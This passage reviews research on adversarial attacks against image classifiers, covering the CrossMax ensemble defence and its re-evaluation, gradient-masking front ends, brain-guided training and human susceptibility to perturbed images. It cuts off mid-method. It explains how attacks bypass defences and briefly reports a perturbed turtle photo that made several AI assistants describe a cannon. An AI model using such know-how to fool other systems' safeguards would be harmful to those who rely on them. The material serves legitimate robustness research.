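The defence makes four copies of each image, at 32 × 32, 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels. It adds random noise to each copy, shifts it by up to three pixels, slightly changes its contrast and colour, and enlarges it to full size. It then stacks the copies into a single input for the network, with twelve channels instead of three.

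The coarse copies restrict the attacker, who needs large, smooth changes to affect them. If shrinking averages the pixels, each value in the 4 × 4 copy is the mean of 64 original pixels. A perturbation of 8/255 with random signs shrinks to about 1/255 in that copy, while one that shifts all 64 pixels in the same direction keeps its full size.

The second part of the defence uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a simple linear classifier to each layer of a 152-layer ResNet and attacked the network's final prediction. This changed the predictions from the last few layers, but most earlier layers still gave the right class. Attacks on early or middle layers also mostly affected only nearby layers. The researchers concluded that if the layers' predictions were combined, an attacker would have to fool many layers together. But each attack targeted only one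 layer, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it is to fool several at once.

The third part, CrossMax, combines the layers' answers. An ordinary average is vulnerable because an attacker can push one layer's score so high that it outweighs the others. CrossMax therefore ignores the highest score for each class, an idea borrowed from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

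The stacked copies alone gave about 40% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, combining layers added about 10 points, and combining three such networks added about 20 more. The 72% figure comes from only 128 images, so chance could have moved it by about eight points either way.

### CrossMax on three layers and three classes

Suppose three layers score a picture of a dog, and an attack has made the late layer give "car" a very high score. The table shows the scores before and after CrossMax adjusts them.

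| Layer | Dog, raw | Car, raw | Cat, raw | Dog, adjusted | Car, adjusted | Cat, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Middle | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Late | 1 | 12 | 2 | −11 | 0 | −9 |
| **Combined** | 3.3 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 0 | −2 | −3 |

The raw scores combine by a plain mean, which gives "car". CrossMax works in three steps:

1. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. The late layer's 12 for "car" becomes 0, and its 1 for "dog" becomes −11.
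2. It subtracts each class's highest remaining score from all the scores for that class. Here this changes only the "cat" column, whose highest score was −1.
3. It takes the second-highest score in each column, and the class with the highest result wins. The answer is "dog".

With three layers, the second-highest score is the median. The released code takes the third-highest, from a larger number of layers.

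CrossMax has corrected the error and also hidden useful information from the attacker. The combined scores stay the same if the late layer's score for "car" rises from 12 to 100, or if the middle layer's rises from 2 to 2.9, because the early layer's −2 still sets the result. The gradient with respect to both scores is therefore zero. A gradient attack gets no signal to raise the middle layer's score, even though CrossMax would answer "car" if that score rose above 5. Under a plain mean, raising either score would change the combined score immediately.

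Fort and Lakshminarayanan checked for gradient masking by replacing the last step of CrossMax with a mean in a CIFAR-100 model that had received light adversarial training. The model's robust accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%. Because much of the robustness remained, they judged accidental masking unlikely. But they attacked each version separately, so the check would not show whether images that fooled the mean version also fooled the CrossMax version.

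### The re-evaluation

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), including AutoAttack's creators Croce and Hein, ran that test and several others in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They trained the defence with its released code and first confirmed the robustness measured with AutoAttack. The larger models behind the 72% and 78% figures were not public, so they remain untested.

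Before designing an attack, the team checked whether gradients were reliable. They plotted the loss on a plane through an image, with one axis pointing towards a known adversarial example. The surface was full of tall spikes where a gradient search would get stuck. Holding the random noise and shifts constant made it much smoother but left a large dip. Averaging the loss over many random draws showed a steadier overall slope with small spikes.

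The team then ran a unit test on the attack itself. They replaced the network's final layer and retrained it so that every image had an adversarial example nearby, which an adequate attack should always find. The attack from the original evaluation succeeded in only 60% of cases.

They then built their own attack in stages. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images at 8/255, averaged over ten runs.

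| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + computed with a mean instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more draws, a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Plain PGD was already more effective than AutoAttack, probably because its many steps partly average out the randomness. The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from computing the perturbation on a copy of the network that used a mean instead of CrossMax, then testing it on the real defence. As with CNN-F's feedback loop, the attack worked better when it ignored part of the defence.

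The second attack was a version of Auto-PGD that also used the mean and averaged over 100 random draws. It began with three times the permitted budget to find promising directions more easily, then shrank the perturbation to 8/255 before the end. On its own, it reduced accuracy to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. The two attacks were built differently but gave similar results, which makes the low figures more credible.

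An undefended network scores about zero at this budget, so the defence may have a small real effect. With 100 images, the 10.9% could be off by about six points in either direction, and a better attack could lower it. The re-evaluation doesn't show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from the multiple resolutions and how much from the noise or the layers.

### An error in the first attack

Fort found a serious mistake in the first version of the re-evaluation. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reported that the attack's perturbations could reach 160/255, twenty times the permitted size.

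The attack ran in several stages, and each stage stayed within 8/255 of the previous stage's output when it should have stayed within 8/255 of the original image. Two stages could therefore change a pixel by up to 16/255, and twenty stages by up to 160/255. That is more than 60% of the brightness range, which is enough to change the object the image shows.

Zhang and colleagues corrected the code and thanked Fort for finding the error. They now save the final images and check them with a separate program, which would have caught it. All the figures in the table above come from the corrected version.

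Fort argues that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" when attacks respect the budget. The corrected figures of 11% and 14% are consistent with this, but they are far below the 62% and 48% measured with AutoAttack on the same models. Fort also argues that attacks within the budget on strong versions of the defence often change an image in ways that people would recognise, so researchers may need to reconsider how they measure robustness. Zhang and colleagues found recognisable changes in only some of their images. In one, the changes to a cat looked like a dog, but in others they formed no recognisable pattern.

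### Why human-looking gradients did not prove robustness

The defence had persuaded people partly because of its pictures. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain grey image and repeatedly changed it to raise the network's score for "apple". This produces something like noise with an ordinary network, but with theirs it produced an apple. When they changed a photograph of a pear in the same way, the changes added an edge that divided the pear into two apples.

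"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it usually look meaningful to people. This idea is appealing because adversarially trained networks often have this property, called perceptually aligned gradients. The images produced by attacking the model also seemed to rule out gradient masking, since an attack using useless gradients would be unlikely to produce a recognisable apple.

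Many robust networks have aligned gradients, but a network with aligned gradients can still be fragile. Zhang and colleagues point to ME-Net, an earlier defence that reconstructs images from incomplete pixels. Its perturbations were also easy to interpret, but it had low robustness on CIFAR-10 under adaptive attacks.

The pictures come from searches that allowed large changes to the image or set no limit on them. The pear, for example, could change by up to 128/255 per pixel value. Such a search shows one direction in which the score rises over a long distance, but robustness at 8/255 requires that no direction leads to a wrong answer within a short distance. A network can respond to the visible shape of an apple and also to a faint pattern that a search misses because random noise obscures its gradient.

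*Ensemble everything everywhere* itself contains evidence that interpretable pictures don't require a robust network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked ordinary pretrained networks, including CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Changing the pixels directly produced noise. When they instead built the perturbation as a sum of patterns at many resolutions, and added noise and small shifts during the search, they got recognisable scenes from the same networks, which were no more robust than before.

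This probably explains much of what the defended network produced. The network takes in copies of the image at four resolutions, so the gradient for each pixel sums one contribution from each copy. Any gradient search on this network therefore builds its perturbation from both coarse and fine patterns, whether or not the network is robust.

The same technique makes attacks transfer better. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used it to alter a photograph of a sea turtle by up to 30/255. GPT-4, Bing Copilot and Claude 3 then described a cannon, while Gemini Advanced still described a turtle. Zhang and colleagues consider the multi-resolution idea valuable for visualising what networks have learned, generating and editing images with a single CLIP model, and making transferable adversarial examples, but not as a defence against worst-case attacks.

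### Where AutoAttack fails

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used a reasonably strong test, the version of AutoAttack intended for randomised networks, but it still missed most of the adversarial examples. On CIFAR-100, the defence misclassified 52% of images under standard testing, including those it got wrong without an attack, and over 85% under the adaptive attack. OPL's main result relies on the same version of AutoAttack.

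This version leaves out Square Attack, so it has no protection against gradient masking. Adding Square Attack back may not be enough. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* shows why, using a gradient-masking front end that has no biological motivation and that its designers never intended as a real defence. The front end is a small denoising network, trained very briefly on adversarial examples with a learning rate of around one millionth. The researchers also built randomised ensembles, which pick one of three classifiers at random to answer each query.

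The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for ResNet-18 classifiers with ordinary training. The last column gives accuracy under PGD that ignores the front end when computing gradients.

| Model | PGD | Square Attack | PGD bypassing the front end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 0% | 1% | not needed |
| One classifier with front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three | 2% | 76% | not needed |
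| Random choice of three with front ends | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stops PGD but not Square Attack, while choosing a classifier at random for each query stops Square Attack but not PGD. Square Attack tries a change and keeps it if the network's output gets worse, and this comparison becomes unreliable when a different classifier may handle the next query. Testing with both attacks therefore exposes a model that uses only one of these defences, but not a model that combines them.

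An ensemble whose classifiers had also received adversarial training at 2/255 gave the most extreme result, keeping 90.8% accuracy under the randomised AutoAttack with Square Attack added. This would beat the RobustBench record by 17 points, although the leaderboard doesn't accept randomised models. Accuracy fell to 18.2% when the team computed perturbations on the classifiers without their front ends and tested the full ensemble on the perturbed images.

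Ensemble Everything Everywhere has the same combination of randomness and masked gradients. The paper also reports that the network became robust only with a small learning rate, and its robust accuracy peaked early in training and then declined. The front end needed similarly gentle training. This similarity may be a coincidence, but it is worth testing.

Randomness alone doesn't defeat AutoAttack. The front-end study also tested ensembles that chose at random among three adversarially trained classifiers of different designs, without front ends. AutoAttack left these ensembles with 29% to 47% accuracy, slightly below the average that their members scored individually under PGD. Ordinary PGD, which didn't average over the random choice, left them with about 65%.

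## Networks trained to match brain recordings

Most of the designs so far began with a guess about which feature of the visual system makes it robust, such as feedback, noise or eye movements. Researchers can avoid guessing by recording a brain's responses to a set of pictures, then training an ordinary classifier to reproduce them while it learns its usual task. If something in the responses protects vision against small disturbances, the network might acquire it even if no one has identified it.

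The training loss has two parts:

total loss = classification loss + α · mismatch with the recordings

The constant α sets the balance between them. One way to measure the mismatch is to have the network predict the recorded responses and add up its errors. Another is to compare similarities, since two pictures that produce similar activity in the brain should also do so in the network. The second way doesn't require matching individual units to neurons.

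Neither part of the loss involves an attack, so any resistance to attacks is a side effect. The trained network is an ordinary feedforward classifier with no randomness, so standard attacks measure its robustness more reliably than they did for CNN-F or Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

### Mouse V1

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed 5,100 greyscale photographs to awake mice and recorded from about 8,000 neurons at a time in V1. For each image i, they listed the neurons' responses, gave unreliable neurons less weight, subtracted the average response and scaled the list to length 1. The similarity of two images is the product of their lists, S = eᵢ · eⱼ, which is at most 1. The mismatch for one pair of images is

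[arctanh(S_network) − arctanh(S_mouse)]²

The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1. If the network's similarity is 0.2 and the mouse's is 0.6, the mismatch is 0.24. If the values are 0.5 and 0.9, the gap is still 0.4 but the mismatch rises to 0.85. The loss therefore penalises errors most for pairs that evoke nearly the same response in the mouse brain.

The mice saw most of the images only once, and single responses are very noisy. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small CNN to predict the responses and calculated the similarities from its predictions. They then trained a ResNet18 to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images and match these similarities.

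At the highest level of Gaussian noise, the network trained with mouse data classified about 50% of images correctly, compared with about 20% for the same network trained without it. Two controls scored in between, one using the mouse similarities in shuffled order and the other using similarities from a layer of VGG19, an ordinary image classifier. Some of the benefit therefore does not depend on information from a brain. Similarities calculated directly from the recordings did not give the same benefit, so the gain also depended on the CNN used to denoise them.

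To test resistance to adversarial attacks, Li and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's answer on each of 1,000 test images, then compared the median sizes. They report that training with the mouse data also improved robustness to these attacks.

Neurons in V1 respond to simple features, so the similarities between their responses to different images may contain little information that the pixels do not. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) tests this by replacing the mouse similarities with similarities between the images' pixels. This improved robustness somewhat against Gaussian noise and the Boundary Attack, but not against transferred FGSM images. Some of the benefit of the mouse recordings may therefore be achievable without animal experiments.

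### Monkey and human recordings from later areas

*Monkey upload* criticises V1 as a target because its responses are noisy and change with the slightest change in the image. Later areas tolerate more variation. *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (Dapello, Kar and colleagues, 2022) used recordings from macaque IT, at the top of the ventral stream. According to *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, matching IT made the networks more robust to attack and brought their behaviour closer to people's.

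*Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared seven areas of the human brain using data from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. The main results use one person's responses to 9,841 photographs.

That is too few photographs to train a good classifier, so the team first trained a separate network for each area to predict its response to any image. They then trained a ResNet18 on 50 ImageNet classes with the loss

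classification loss + α · ‖n(x) − g(x)‖²

Here g(x) is the predicted brain response to image x, and n(x) is the classifier's own estimate of that response, which it computes from its last layer of features. After training, the team removed the part that produces n(x) and attacked only the classifier.

They trained four controls. One had no guidance, and one had to match a predictor with random weights. The other two used the working predictors for V1 and for TO, a later visual area, but gave the predictors a different image from the one the classifier was learning.

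The four controls were about equally vulnerable to L∞ PGD, and all seven guided networks were less vulnerable. Guidance from V1 or V2 helped least, V4 helped more, and TO helped most. The order was the same under FGSM, AutoAttack and two L2 attacks. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100. Recordings from three other people gave a similar order.

Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation because the results agreed with those from AutoAttack, which includes an attack that doesn't use gradients. The guided networks also resisted adversarial images generated using the unguided network better than the other controls did.

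The size of the gain is harder to judge, because Shao and colleagues report accuracy under attack as a fraction of each network's clean accuracy. A network whose accuracy falls from 60% to 36% scores 0.60, while one that falls from 80% to 40% scores only 0.50, although it classifies more attacked images correctly.

The order of the areas may also partly reflect data quality. TO is a motion-sensitive area that researchers less often associate with object recognition, but it had the cleanest fMRI signal and the most accurate predictor. Shao and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell which of these explains its lead.

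The mismatched controls show that the guidance must contain information about the image, but not that this information must come from a brain. Responses in later areas reflect what a picture contains, so matching them may work like training on richer labels. A predictor trained on similarities between captions would be a useful control for this, and the photographs came from MSCOCO, which includes written captions.

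Training a network on brain recordings could also give it the benefits of feedback, even if it has no feedback connections. fMRI is too slow to separate V1's initial response from activity caused by signals from higher areas. Shao and colleagues therefore leave open whether the V1-guided network benefited from V1's own features or from the way feedback changes them.

### Do the gains come from ignoring fine detail?

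An image can be split into waves of different spatial frequency, measured in cycles per image. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies carry fine texture. Ordinary networks rely heavily on fine texture, which small perturbations easily disturb. Training on brain data may improve robustness simply by making networks rely on lower frequencies. If so, researchers could get the same effect by blurring some training images.

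A rival explanation concerns a narrow middle band of spatial frequencies, from 28 to 56 cycles per image, that human object recognition seems to depend on. Ordinary blurring leaves part of this "human channel" intact, so earlier experiments with blur could not distinguish between the two explanations.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, began by measuring which frequencies the guided networks use. They attacked each network with PGD at 4/255 and calculated the share of the perturbation in each frequency band. Because the perturbation's size is limited, the attack should concentrate it in the bands where the network is most sensitive. The table gives the rank correlation, across guided and control networks, between a band's share of the perturbation and the network's robustness.

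| Band, cycles per image | Correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

These correlations fit both explanations. To test whether either band produces robustness, the team trained new networks, without brain data, to favour one band or the other. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training images with versions whose phase was scrambled outside the chosen band. Phase determines where the waves in an image line up to form edges and shapes, so scrambling it destroys the structure at those frequencies but leaves the strength of every frequency unchanged. The test images were ordinary photographs, and the PGD budgets ranged from 1/255 to 7/255.

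| Band left intact in the scrambled images | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human channel | Worse, and worse still with more scrambled images |
| Below 3.5 cycles per image | The same or slightly better |
| Wider low-frequency ranges | The same or slightly better |
| Human channel in some images, lowest band in others | Worse |

The networks pushed towards low frequencies changed their frequency use far more than the guided networks did, but gained much less robustness. If lower frequencies were the main cause, the larger shift should have produced at least as large a gain. Relying less on fine detail may therefore account for some of the benefit of brain data, but not all of it.

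In a further test, scrambling only the human channel reduced robustness, but scrambling only the lowest frequencies reduced it more. This also suggests that low frequencies contribute to robustness.

The result for the human channel is less certain than that for low frequencies, because the published formula centres the intact band on 2^4.5, or about 23 cycles per image, below the stated range of 28 to 56. The formula may contain a misprint or use different units, since the team reports that the networks did shift towards the intended band. If the formula is correct as printed, the experiment mostly tested a neighbouring band.

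Changing the training images is one way to change which frequencies a network uses. Another is to put a fixed blurring layer in front of the network, which Shao and colleagues say improved robustness in earlier work. They point out that such a layer also changes the gradients an attacker uses, so the improvement might not be real.

The team suggests that the guided networks are robust because they arrange images so that each kind of object forms a compact group that is easy to separate from the rest. The frequency-trained networks hardly moved towards the brain's arrangement. The team also cites evidence that copying only the coarse outline of the brain's arrangement qualitatively reproduces the benefit, which makes it more plausible that a source other than brain recordings could supply that outline.

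### Robust networks also become more brain-like

Experiments that train networks on brain data vary how closely the networks match the brain and then measure their robustness. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) did the reverse in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, testing how well the features of adversarially trained networks predicted the responses of 166 neurons in macaque V1. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 predicted these responses better than ordinary versions did, although their training used no brain data.

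Across 40 networks, accuracy under attack had a correlation of 0.77 with how well the networks predicted V1 responses. This agrees with the correlation that motivated VOneNet, which came from different recordings and a slightly different set of networks. Both correlations are open to the objection that robustness may produce the resemblance to V1. The shuffled controls in the guidance experiments are better evidence that matching the brain can produce robustness.

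Kong and colleagues also looked for a property that might explain the link. They divided the activity in V1 into independent patterns and ranked them by how much each one varies between images. The variation of the nth pattern is roughly proportional to 1/nᵃ, with a close to 1. The hundredth pattern varies 1% as much as the first when a = 1 and 10% as much when a = 0.5, so much more of the activity in a network with the lower value represents fine detail. According to a theory by Stringer and colleagues, tiny changes to an image can cause unlimited changes in activity when a is below 1.

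Adversarial training raised *a*, as the theory predicts, but *a* stayed far below 1. Across the 40 networks, *a* had a correlation of only 0.36 with robustness, and even that depended on the statistical method. Differences in *a* therefore explain little of the difference in robustness between networks.

Robust networks also had more units tuned to middle frequencies, as V1 does, though the change was small. The score for similarity to V1 rose from 0.763 to 0.817 in ResNet-50 and from 0.771 to 0.790 in ResNet-18. Kong and colleagues suggest that the visual system may be robust partly because it ignores high frequencies. The 2026 experiments suggest this is a minor part of the explanation.

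Other comparisons also link robustness to similarity with the brain. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, resistance to adversarial attack was the only measure of generalisation that predicted how well a network matched neurons' responses to naturalistic images. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports that small image changes shift responses in directions similar to the human brain's in robust networks, but not in standard ones. However, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites evidence that robust networks still make different errors from people and may not use human-like features without explicit alignment.

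### Training on what an infant sees

Training can also imitate the experience that shapes a brain, rather than the brain's responses. Newborns see blurred, low-contrast images with little colour, and their vision improves over years. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a "developmental visual diet" (DVD), in which the images change over the course of training from what a newborn would see to what a 25-year-old would. In the main version, each pass through the training set stands for two months of life.

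The diet blurs each image, mixes it with a greyscale copy, and removes its weakest frequency components. At the start of training, the main version removes components with less than about one ten-thousandth of the strongest component's power. All three effects fade as the simulated child grows.

Under PGD, the main DVD version of ResNet-50 kept 39% accuracy, compared with 11% for the ordinary version. Under FGSM, the figures were 40% and 17%. These gains are large, but the perturbation budgets were tiny, from 0.0001 to 0.001, apparently on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the largest budget would be 0.255/255, about 31 times smaller than 8/255 and almost the same as the smallest budget in the VOneNet tests.

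Lu and colleagues also claim robustness to black-box attacks, but all three attacks add random noise without searching for a harmful perturbation. These results are therefore evidence about robustness to image corruptions.

Among networks trained with only one of the three changes, those trained with the contrast change gained the most in robustness and in their tendency to classify objects by shape instead of texture. The gradual loss of blur contributed less than might be expected, which fits the finding that a shift to low frequencies isn't enough by itself.

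Relying on shape is probably not enough to resist attack either. Training on stylised photographs also makes networks favour shape, but the network trained this way in the VOneNet comparison was barely harder to attack than the undefended one. Lu and colleagues found that showing the developmental stages in random order weakened the preference for shape, but they don't report whether it also affected resistance to adversarial attacks.

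### How the gains compare with adversarial training

Researchers have directly compared only some of these methods with adversarial training. Machiraju and colleagues found that four brain-inspired models, including one trained to match mouse V1 recordings, were less robust than adversarially trained networks at perturbation sizes of 4/255 and 8/255.

Lu and colleagues adversarially trained three comparison networks, using PGD at budgets of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. These networks did well against gradient attacks but worse than the DVD network against random noise. At the highest level of salt-and-pepper noise, the DVD network was about twice as accurate. It also took 4.6 times less computation to train. DVD training therefore looks like a good alternative to adversarial training for noisy or degraded images. The white-box tests do not show that it is a good alternative for resisting attacks,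 because they did not go above 0.001, the smallest budget used in the adversarial training.

The human-guided networks were tested with larger perturbation budgets, up to 7/255. However, the 2024 comparison used ordinary networks with different amounts of weight decay, a common method of keeping weights small, and did not include an adversarially trained network. The published scores are fractions of clean accuracy or averages over several budgets, on 50 ImageNet classes, so they can't be compared with the RobustBench record on CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained ResNet18 on the same 50 classes would provide a reference point, and adding brain guidance to that network would show whether the recordings contribute anything beyond adversarial training.

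## Are human and monkey vision robust?

Brain-inspired defences rest on the assumption that the visual system resists adversarial attack. The usual evidence is that people easily recognise images that fool a network. But those images were made for that network, so showing them to a person is a transfer attack on a very different system, and many weak defences have looked strong against transfer attacks.

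The assumption that vision is robust can also mean different things. Individual neurons might respond almost identically to an image before and after a small change, or their responses might change while the person's answer stays right. Or both the responses and the answers might be fragile, and vision only seems robust because nobody can compute the perturbations that would break it. Network designers would then have no robustness to copy.

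### Substitutes for a white-box attack on a brain

Nobody has measured all the connection strengths in a primate's visual cortex, so an attacker cannot compute the gradients that PGD needs. Attacks that need no gradients are also impractical. Square Attack's 5,000 queries on a single picture would take a person almost three hours at two seconds each, and the person would grow tired and remember what the picture showed. Random changes are easy to test, but they rarely do much harm to either primate vision or networks.

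To test biological vision, researchers attack a substitute for the brain. They can attack artificial networks and show the resulting images to people, or they can fit a network to an animal's neural responses, attack that model, and show the images to the same animal. Either method can miss perturbations that would work, so a successful attack sets a lower bound on how vulnerable the brain is, and a failed attack may only mean that the substitute was poor.

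### Adversarial images seen for 63 milliseconds

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) attacked ten ImageNet classifiers at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. They gave each network a first layer that blurs the image more towards the edges, as the eye does. The perturbation changed pixel values by up to 32/255, which people can notice. They kept only images that fooled all ten networks.

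Thirty-eight people then chose whether each picture showed a cat or a dog, a spider or a snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a mask of ten high-contrast random patterns lasting 20 milliseconds each. As a control, the team added the same perturbation upside down, which keeps its size and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. The upside-down version hardly affected two further networks that the upright version fooled in 57% to 89% of cases.

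The table gives the number of people who were less accurate on adversarial images than on each kind of comparison image.

| Classes | People tested | Less accurate than on clean images | Less accurate than with the perturbation upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

In a later paper by an overlapping team, people made more errors on adversarial images than on the upside-down controls. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 4 to 9 percentage points. Cohen's d, which measures the difference relative to the spread between participants, was 0.66. The same kind of attack reduced the ten source networks' accuracy to zero.

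In another condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", by up to 40/255, and have to choose between cat and dog. They picked the class targeted by the perturbation more often than chance for all three pairs, so the perturbation did more than make pictures harder to see.

Researchers often cite this study as evidence that feedback protects vision. Elsayed and colleagues argue that the images fool people who see them briefly but not people with unlimited time, which suggests that lateral and top-down connections matter. They suggest that these connections may make people more robust, or that people may still be highly vulnerable to attacks that can't be found using feedforward networks, because those networks differ too much from human vision. The second interpretation would give designers no reason to expect feedback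 to make models robust.

The comparison with unlimited viewing was also informal. Elsayed and colleagues invited readers to check that the printed images still showed the original objects. They also surveyed 13 participants by email about one picture of a spider. They did not run the full experiment without the time limit.

### Does a mask switch off feedback?

The argument also assumes that a brief, masked picture gets mostly feedforward processing. Some recordings support this. *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking* describes single-cell studies in which masks suppressed the V1 activity that came more than 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared but generally left the earlier response intact. *The Fastest Saccadic Responses Escape Visual Masking* reports that masks also don't affect people's fastest eye movements towards a target.

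But researchers disagree about how masks work. *Beyond core object recognition* describes three accounts:

- The mask's signal travels through a fast feedforward channel and disrupts the picture's signal in a slower one.
- The mask disrupts top-down feedback.
- The mask interferes through lateral inhibition.

Only the second account singles out top-down feedback, and the first involves no recurrence at all.

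Timing is another problem. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* cites an experiment in which V1 first responded about 73 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and feedback seemed to reach it about 27 milliseconds later, at about 100 milliseconds. If a mask shown 63 milliseconds after the picture appears takes equally long to reach V1, it arrives at about 136 milliseconds, more than 30 milliseconds after feedback starts arriving. The mask may therefore shorten recurrent processing, but it doesn't prevent it. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* also notes that feedforward and recurrent activity soon overlap in space and time.

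Even with a perfect mask, there would be a simpler explanation than feedback. People make almost no mistakes when they have plenty of time, so a small effect is hard to see. Suppose a person's evidence for the right answer is normally distributed and averages 1, measured in standard deviations, and she answers wrongly whenever it falls below zero. She is wrong 15.9% of the time, and a perturbation that lowers the average by 0.3 raises this to 24.2%. With more time she gathers more evidence, and the average rises to 3. The same perturbation now raises her error rate from 0.13% to 0.35%, which a small experiment would probably miss. The increase is smaller even though feedback has corrected nothing and the perturbation removes as much evidence as before.

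Elsayed and colleagues chose brief exposures partly because a change in accuracy is hard to measure when people are nearly perfect on clean images. The same problem affects other masking experiments. Maniquet and colleagues found that masks significantly reduced accuracy on hard images but not on easy ones, for which accuracy was above 90%. This fits the evidence that recurrence helps with hard images, but a ceiling on accuracy could produce a similar pattern.

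One result in the 2018 study hints at later correction. When neither answer was right, people's quick choices followed the attack, but their slow choices did not reliably do so. However, the participants decided when to respond, so the quick answers may have come from the images on which the attack worked best. A better test would assign viewing times at random and adjust the difficulty of the clean images so that people were equally accurate on them at every viewing time.

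### Small biases with unlimited viewing

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues made the missing comparison five years later in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). Fifty people recruited online did the cat-or-dog task with no time limit. They got 13.5% of the adversarial images wrong and 8.9% of the controls. The difference of 4.6 percentage points is within the range found in the masked experiment.

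The two experiments contradict the claim that the effect disappears when people can look for as long as they like. They don't show that viewing time makes no difference, because they also differed in other ways and the second covered only one pair of classes. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that part of the effect may come from large perturbations covering important details of the picture, which extra time would not restore.

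They then tested perturbations of 2/255 to 16/255, the range common in machine-learning research. In three experiments, each with almost 400 people, participants viewed two altered versions of one picture side by side for as long as they wanted, then chose the one that looked more like a named class. The table gives example comparisons, and its last column shows the 95% confidence interval for how far choices favoured the attacker's prediction, relative to the 50% expected from guessing.

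| First version | Second version | Question | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, made more cat-like to networks | Cat, made less cat-like | Which is more cat-like? | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | The same perturbation, mirrored | Which is more cat-like? | 5 to 7 points |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | The same object, perturbed towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like, or more truck-like? | 5 to 7 points |

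The last comparison is the most convincing. People chose differently between the same two images depending on the question, so they can't have been picking whichever image looked more distorted.

The effect was small but reliable even at a budget of 2/255. In comparisons like the cat-and-truck one, people made the choice the attack was designed to produce on 52% of trials at this budget, while a network not used to make the images did so on 85.3%.

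These experiments show that people are sensitive to the perturbations, but not that the perturbations fool them. When participants had to name the object in a single image, they made relatively few mistakes even at 16/255. The experimenters also told participants that their answers would be compared with a machine's on the same task. This may have encouraged some people to guess what a machine would see, which people can do fairly well according to *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of the agreement between people and machines in such experiments to educated guesses from features such as colour, and reports that agreement fell to near chance with better controls. That criticism concerned other, less subtle images, and the reversed questions answer part of it, since even someone who is guessing has to pick up something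 from the perturbation.

Human susceptibility in a transfer test also depends partly on which network the researchers attack. In a fifth experiment, people compared perturbations from convolutional networks with perturbations from self-attention networks, which relate distant parts of an image directly. They more often judged the self-attention version to look like the attacker's class. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, and people more often chose the images with stronger edges.

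Veerabadran and colleagues give four possible reasons why people are less affected than networks: recurrence, richer visual experience, a wider range of tasks and better representations of three-dimensional objects. None of their experiments varied recurrence. They support its benefits by citing work on artificial networks, including CNN-F, whose apparent robustness depended heavily on which attack the testers used.

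### Attacking neurons in a monkey's cortex

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, took the more direct approach of fitting a model to neurons and attacking it. They recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's inferior temporal (IT) cortex. For each site, they defined sensitivity at budget ε as

s(ε) = average over images x of [ max |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ, with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

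Here r is the site's response in spikes, and σ is the standard deviation of its responses to different clean images. Dividing by σ makes neurons comparable with artificial units, whose outputs have no physical scale.

The maximum requires a search, which Guo and colleagues ran over six days:

1. They started with an adversarially trained ResNet50 and added one output for each recording site.
2. For each site, they used PGD to find the perturbation that the model predicted would change the response most, in either direction.
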